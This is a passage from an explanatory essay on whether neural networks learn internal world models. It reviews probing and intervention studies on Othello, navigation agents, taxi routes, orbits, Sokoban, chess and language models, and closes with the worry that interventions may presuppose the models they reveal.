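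Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turned this practice into a definition. They also use a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. Let $w$ be the state of a real room, $\alpha(w)$ the camera's picture of it, and $f_1$ the network's processing up to a certain layer. Let $\varphi(w)$ be the robot's position on a simple floor plan. The layer contains a model if there is a probe $g$ such that

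$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

In words, reading the position from the network gives the same answer as reading it from the room. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ have to be simple, because otherwise someone could choose any complicated $g$ and define the "model" as its output.

A layer can meet this condition for uninteresting reasons, so the definition comes with further tests. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute it from the input. Counts of which words appear near each other already contain rough geography, so a linear probe that finds the locations of cities inside a language model doesn't show that the network learned them. The model is "emergent" only if no equally simple function can compute it from the output. A network trained to label reviews as happy or angry will contain the reviewer's mood, but this isn't emergent because the mood can be read from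 the labels. The model is "causal" if it determines some aspect of what the network does. In one network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, a single neuron tracked the writer's mood. When researchers fixed this neuron at one value, the network wrote positive text, and at another value it wrote negative text.

A network has a state representation if it passes the causal test, but if it passes only the other tests, it just encodes information. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave out simulation because they want criteria that researchers can already test, and they leave the effects of actions to later work.

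They also refuse to infer that a system has a model from its accuracy alone. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses correctly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they see no use in saying it has a model of the game. They think the debate is about how systems work, and often about whether good performance will carry over to new situations, neither of which can be determined from a high score on familiar inputs.

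### An Othello board made from lists of moves

The best-known case is a network that learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it only the names of the squares played, such as C5 or D6, without the rules or a view of the board, and it learned to predict the next square.

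After training, the Othello network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. The researchers also trained a network only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memory for particular games can't explain the result.

The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least a fifth of the squares wrong. A small neural network used as a probe got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, and about 26% wrong when applied to an untrained network. So training had produced something the list of moves did not supply by itself.

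To test whether the network used its internal representation of the board, researchers altered its inner activity until the probe read one square differently. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The original predictions contained 2.68 mistakes per position when judged against that board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, and the predictions after the alteration contained 0.12. For boards that no legal game could produce, the number fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

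*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network represents the board more simply than these probes suggested. The network predicts both players' moves in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Colour is harder for a linear probe to read because it depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. "My" disc is black on black's turns and white on white's, and no weighted sum of the two facts gives the colour. Nanda and colleagues could change the predicted moves just by adding the probe's pattern to the network's activity, with 0.10 mistakes per position.

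The network therefore represents the state of the board, but it may not compute that state systematically. According to Millière and Buckner, later work suggests a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. One rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player has just taken square A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. It does not cover the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

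Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes predicts the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. This happens more often as the board fills up. Empty squares are then more likely to be legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Still, altering the network's internal representation of the board changed its predictions correctly in late positions too.

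The local rules count against one account of how the network works out the board. The network could hardly replay the game move by move anyway, since it has eight layers, each of which runs once per prediction, and a game has up to 60 moves. The rules don't undermine the evidence that the network works out the board and uses it, since a person could also fill in a board from a long list of rules of thumb. But they do matter in unfamiliar situations, because a rule for one corner doesn't help in another.

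Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that the network simulates sequences of future moves. Its training did little to encourage this, because it rewarded legal moves rather than winning ones.

### A map in the memory of a blind agent

An agent moving through a house has to rely on what it has stored, whereas the Othello network receives the whole list of moves every time. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to reach a given point, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. The robots sensed only their own movement. They learned by a model-free method, from rewards for getting closer and for arriving.

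The robots reached the goal 95% of the time in houses they had never entered, mostly by following walls. Robots without memory almost never reached it. Performance kept improving until the memory covered the last 1,000 steps, or about 89 metres of travel, so the robots were using information from much earlier in the route. They had no collision sensor, but a linear probe could detect with 98% accuracy whether the last action had ended in a collision.

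To find out what else the memory held, the researchers copied it from a robot that had finished its journey into a second robot, which then made the same journey. The first robots scored 63% and the second 85%, where 100% means that every attempt succeeds by the shortest route. The second robots skipped the first ones' detours, and did equally well on the return journey. Second robots that started with an empty memory scored only about 13 points lower, so the copied memory explains only part of the gain.

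A separate network could also produce a rough floor plan from the memory. On average, the overlap between the free space in the plan and the true free space was 32.5% of their combined area, compared with 12.5% when the separate network used the memory of an untrained network led along the same path.

These tests are good evidence that the memory encodes the layout of the house. They are weaker evidence of how the first robot used that layout, because the second robot and the floor-plan network were themselves trained to read such memories. The shortcuts also don't require planning. Wijmans and colleagues found that the memory kept little about places visited on detours, and a route recorded without its loops is already a shorter route.

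The researchers found no convincing floor plan in the memory of robots that had a depth camera. They suspect that these robots learn an easier solution. Brooks would have expected this, since a robot that can see a wall has less need to remember it.

### Directions through Manhattan

The network that gave directions in Manhattan, mentioned at the start, raised a different doubt, that a network might track its position and still lack a consistent map of how places connect. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained several networks on taxi routes. Each predicted the next turn from a start, a destination and the compass directions taken so far. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. Nearly all its predicted turns were legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current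 intersection in 91% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues used a simple game to show why making legal moves is weak evidence of an internal world model. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and the game ends when all the columns are full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

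A stricter test uses longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same turns can follow, so a network with a consistent map should accept the same continuations after both. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and one trained on random walks scored 0.50. If two routes lead to different intersections, some continuations should be legal after only one of them. The random-walk network recognised almost all of these, and the shortest-route network only a fifth.

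The researchers then added detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random. The table gives the share of routes that stayed legal and reached the destination.

| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

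Finally, they drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. When they instead added random mistakes to correct routes, as often as the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the map of New York.

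That conclusion has not held up for the random-walk network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside it. They could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections. Given the network's activity at one intersection and a legal move, a probe identified the next intersection 89% of the time, even at intersections left out of the probe's training.

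The network also uses its internal representation of the taxi's position to choose moves. Beckmann and colleagues tested cases in which the taxi was one move from its destination. They changed the represented position to a different intersection, also one move from the destination but in another direction. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the move that would have been right from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it 8% of the time when the edit used randomly chosen intersections.

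The bad routes occurred because the network misrepresented the taxi's position. It represents over 4,500 intersections as patterns across 1,600 numbers, so the patterns overlap. In training, the taxi was almost never still far from its destination after many moves. When this did happen, the pattern for its true position became weak, and the pattern for another intersection could become stronger. The network then output a turn that was legal at that other intersection. Strengthening the correct pattern after every move raised the share of fully legal routes from 91.5% to 97.3%, which is the kind of evidence for misrepresentation that Millière and Buckner describe.

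A driver who has a perfect map but has lost her place will also make impossible turns, and a map drawn from her route will be nonsense. The random mistakes that Vafa and colleagues added for comparison were unlike a lost driver's, because they did not depend on where the taxi was or how long it had been driving. However, their results for the networks trained on shortest routes stand. In the network of this kind that Vafa and colleagues had tested most, Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi's position with 90% accuracy at only 13% of intersections. A network trained only on shortest routes has little chance to learn what happens after a wrong turn.

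The random-walk network does not seem to plan its route, as there is no sign that it compares whole routes before choosing one. Beckmann and colleagues found an inner compass that represents the direction of the destination. Setting it to north or south made the taxi go that way, and removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations very hard to reach. The network's representation of its position makes legal turns more likely, and the compass makes turns towards the destination more likely. Information in the network about where streets lead helps it update its position after a turn.

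Changes in training can improve such maps. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better agreement between routes that end in the same place when a network trained on shortest routes learns to predict several turns at a time. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, one of which also learned to predict its own next inner state. A probe recovered 95% of street connections from the network with this extra training and 82% from the other. This fits the result with robot arms, where learning to predict improved a network's representation of the present.

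### Orbits that follow the wrong law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts the positions of planets has also learned the law that moves them. They trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that already represented masses, distances and velocities should have needed few examples to do this well.

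The network's predicted forces were badly wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a meaningless law that changed with the selection of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. Their method tests how the network generalises from a few examples, without examining its internals. They chose this approach because, they argue, people use models in the same way when they draw conclusions from little data.

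Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for two neighbouring intervals had no more in common than those for opposite ends of the solar system. The network had to learn which intervals were close together, but learned this only roughly. Points on a circular orbit ended up in four blurred clusters. Without accurate distances, the network was unlikely to find a force that depends on distance.

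Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted orbits well, but what they contained depended on how much of the past they could use. Networks with a long record of positions fitted an ellipse through them and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. Networks restricted to the most recent positions represented the gravitational force. Newton's laws make this possible, because for a short time step $\Delta t$ the next position is approximately

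$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity at the present position. Two positions and the force are enough, and with so few positions there is no long curve to fit.

Both kinds of network predict, so good predictions don't reveal which kind of model produced them. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale of models that includes the orrery and the simulator. A model of the ellipse resembles the orrery, while a simulator requires the force.

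### Networks that look ahead

The board, the floor plan and the street map represent how things are, but two studies of games found representations of what is going to happen. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned by a model-free method and had no separate part for predicting or searching, but its network processed each position several times before the agent moved.

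Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, whether and from which side the agent would later step onto it, and whether and in which direction it would later push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a plan across the warehouse. While the agent was still processing the position, it extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers wrote a different route into the agent's inner activity, the agent tended to follow it. The plans appeared in training around the time the agent began to benefit from extra processing time before moving.

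An agent about to turn left will contain some sign of this, so reading its next few moves from its internal state would not be strong evidence of planning. The agent's revisions to its plan, its response when the plan is altered, and its improvement with extra time are much stronger evidence. The plan describes where the agent's pushes will move the boxes and guides those pushes, so it counts as a predictive model that the agent uses. It is less clear whether the agent simulates, because a plan laid out across a whole grid at once can be made without working through the positions in order.

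The other study examined the chess network of Leela Chess Zero, which plays very well without a separate search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues reported that the network represents future moves and that its choice of move depends on them in certain positions. The network has separate internal activity for each square of the board, which helps researchers locate a future move. They chose positions with a clear best line consisting of a move, the opponent's reply and a second move. Disturbing the activity for the square where the second move would land impaired the choice of the first move to an unusual degree. A simple probe of the network's activity also identified the second move in 92% of such positions.

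Jenner and colleagues selected positions where looking ahead should matter, so their result does not show how often the network looks ahead, or whether it compares several lines of play. Diogo Cruz, who continued this work in 2025, found signs that the network does compare several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

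### What language models contain

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word or part of a word. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from this that the models only predict words, since we can know how a system learned without knowing what it learned. The best way to find out is again to examine the network's internal workings.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, plans rhymes. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and found that its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings before it wrote any of the second line. Without intervention, the model ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed its representation of "rabbit", it ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted a representation of "green", it ended with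 "green". The rest of the line changed to fit the ending, so the planned word guided the words before it.

This is clear evidence of looking ahead, but the model was anticipating its own text. Simulating a world would require more, such as working out what happens to a glass of water when somebody turns over the tray it is on. In 2025, Melanie Mitchell compared the geography found in language models to a map, and their ability to track who is doing what in a story to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. She knew of little evidence for anything like a detailed simulator of causes.

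Some small networks have learned general procedures for tracking changes. Millière and Buckner describe one trained on simple programs in which one variable takes its value from another, which takes its value from a third. At first the network relied on shallow shortcuts, but by the end of training it had a mechanism that followed the chain whatever the variables and values were. Interventions confirmed that it used this mechanism. The network learned nothing else, though. The same paper describes a general language model in which researchers found a mechanism for solving syllogisms. This mechanism worked regardless of subject matter, but other parts of the model could override it when a valid conclusion contradicted what the model had learned about the world.

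Researchers in this area often find that a system has a representation but fails to use it. Beckmann and colleagues cite 2026 work by Michael Lepori and others, who found that language models can build a representation from the text they are given and then fail to use it when a task requires it. Similarly, some people drew a good plan of the virtual maze but missed the shortcut.

The older evidence of incoherence may partly reflect this. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually did not accept the same further clues after both, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is now far out of date. Like the map drawn from taxi routes, the test also uses only the model's output, so it cannot distinguish a model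 that has no representation of the seats from one that has a representation but loses track of it.

Newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them another way to simulate. A model can describe a situation, write down what a move would change, read that description and continue from there, much as Potapov's agents improved in the maze by taking notes. This lets it solve problems that take more steps than its layers could handle in one pass. The written steps are a readable simulation if they predict the results of actions and the answer depends on them.

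Millière and Buckner report evidence that whether a model's written steps are correct can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is correct, and that models trained on nonsensical steps sometimes do better. To find out whether the answer depends on the steps, researchers would have to change a step and see whether the answer changes, as they do with inner activity. There is less doubt when a model writes a working program of an unfamiliar game and tests moves in it, because researchers can check the program's predictions and observe how the model uses it.

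Even finding a simulator inside a language model might not settle whether the model understands what it writes about. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) adopts a strong definition of a world model, as one that tracks states, captures causes and predicts consequences. It then uses cases from the philosophy of science to question whether having such a model is enough for human-level understanding.

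### Whether the experiment assumes its result

Richens and colleagues, who proved that an outsider can recover a transition function from a capable agent's choices, raised the objection that an intervention may presuppose the model it is supposed to reveal. To change a square on the Othello network's inner board, the experimenter has to assume that there is a board, decide what its squares can contain, and train a probe to find them. The experimenter then uses the rules of Othello to judge whether the change succeeded.

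The worry is most serious when the intervention method is powerful. Li and colleagues used a step-by-step search to adjust the activity in several layers until the probe produced the desired output. Such a search might change the network's moves through some mechanism unrelated to a board.

A defender of probing can reply that the assumption is a hypothesis that often fails. Linear probes for black and white did badly, and researchers had to describe the board in terms of "mine" and "yours" instead. The same methods found no convincing floor plan in sighted robots and only a poor map in the taxi network trained on shortest routes. If probes and interventions always found what the experimenter assumed, they should have succeeded in these cases too.

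The controls also strengthen the evidence. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect as the search by adding one fixed pattern, which makes it much less likely that the edit led to the right moves by accident. In the taxi network, edits with the wrong intersections rarely produced the right turn. The impossible Othello boards are perhaps the best evidence, because the experimenter chose only which square to change, and the network's predictions still followed the rules on positions that its training could not have contained.

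This reply does not help with negative results. A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for, so a network might hold a good map in a form that nobody has tried. Linear probes failed to find the Othello board because researchers were testing for the wrong property, and for some time this failure made it look as if the network did not represent the board in a simple form.

Richens and colleagues' method uses only the agent's choices, so it needs no assumptions about what is inside the agent. But it too starts from a description that the outsider supplies, in this case a list of the environment's states and actions, and it recovers only the probabilities that connect them. It also cannot show that the agent uses those probabilities, whereas an intervention can at least show that changing a particular inner state changes what the agent does.
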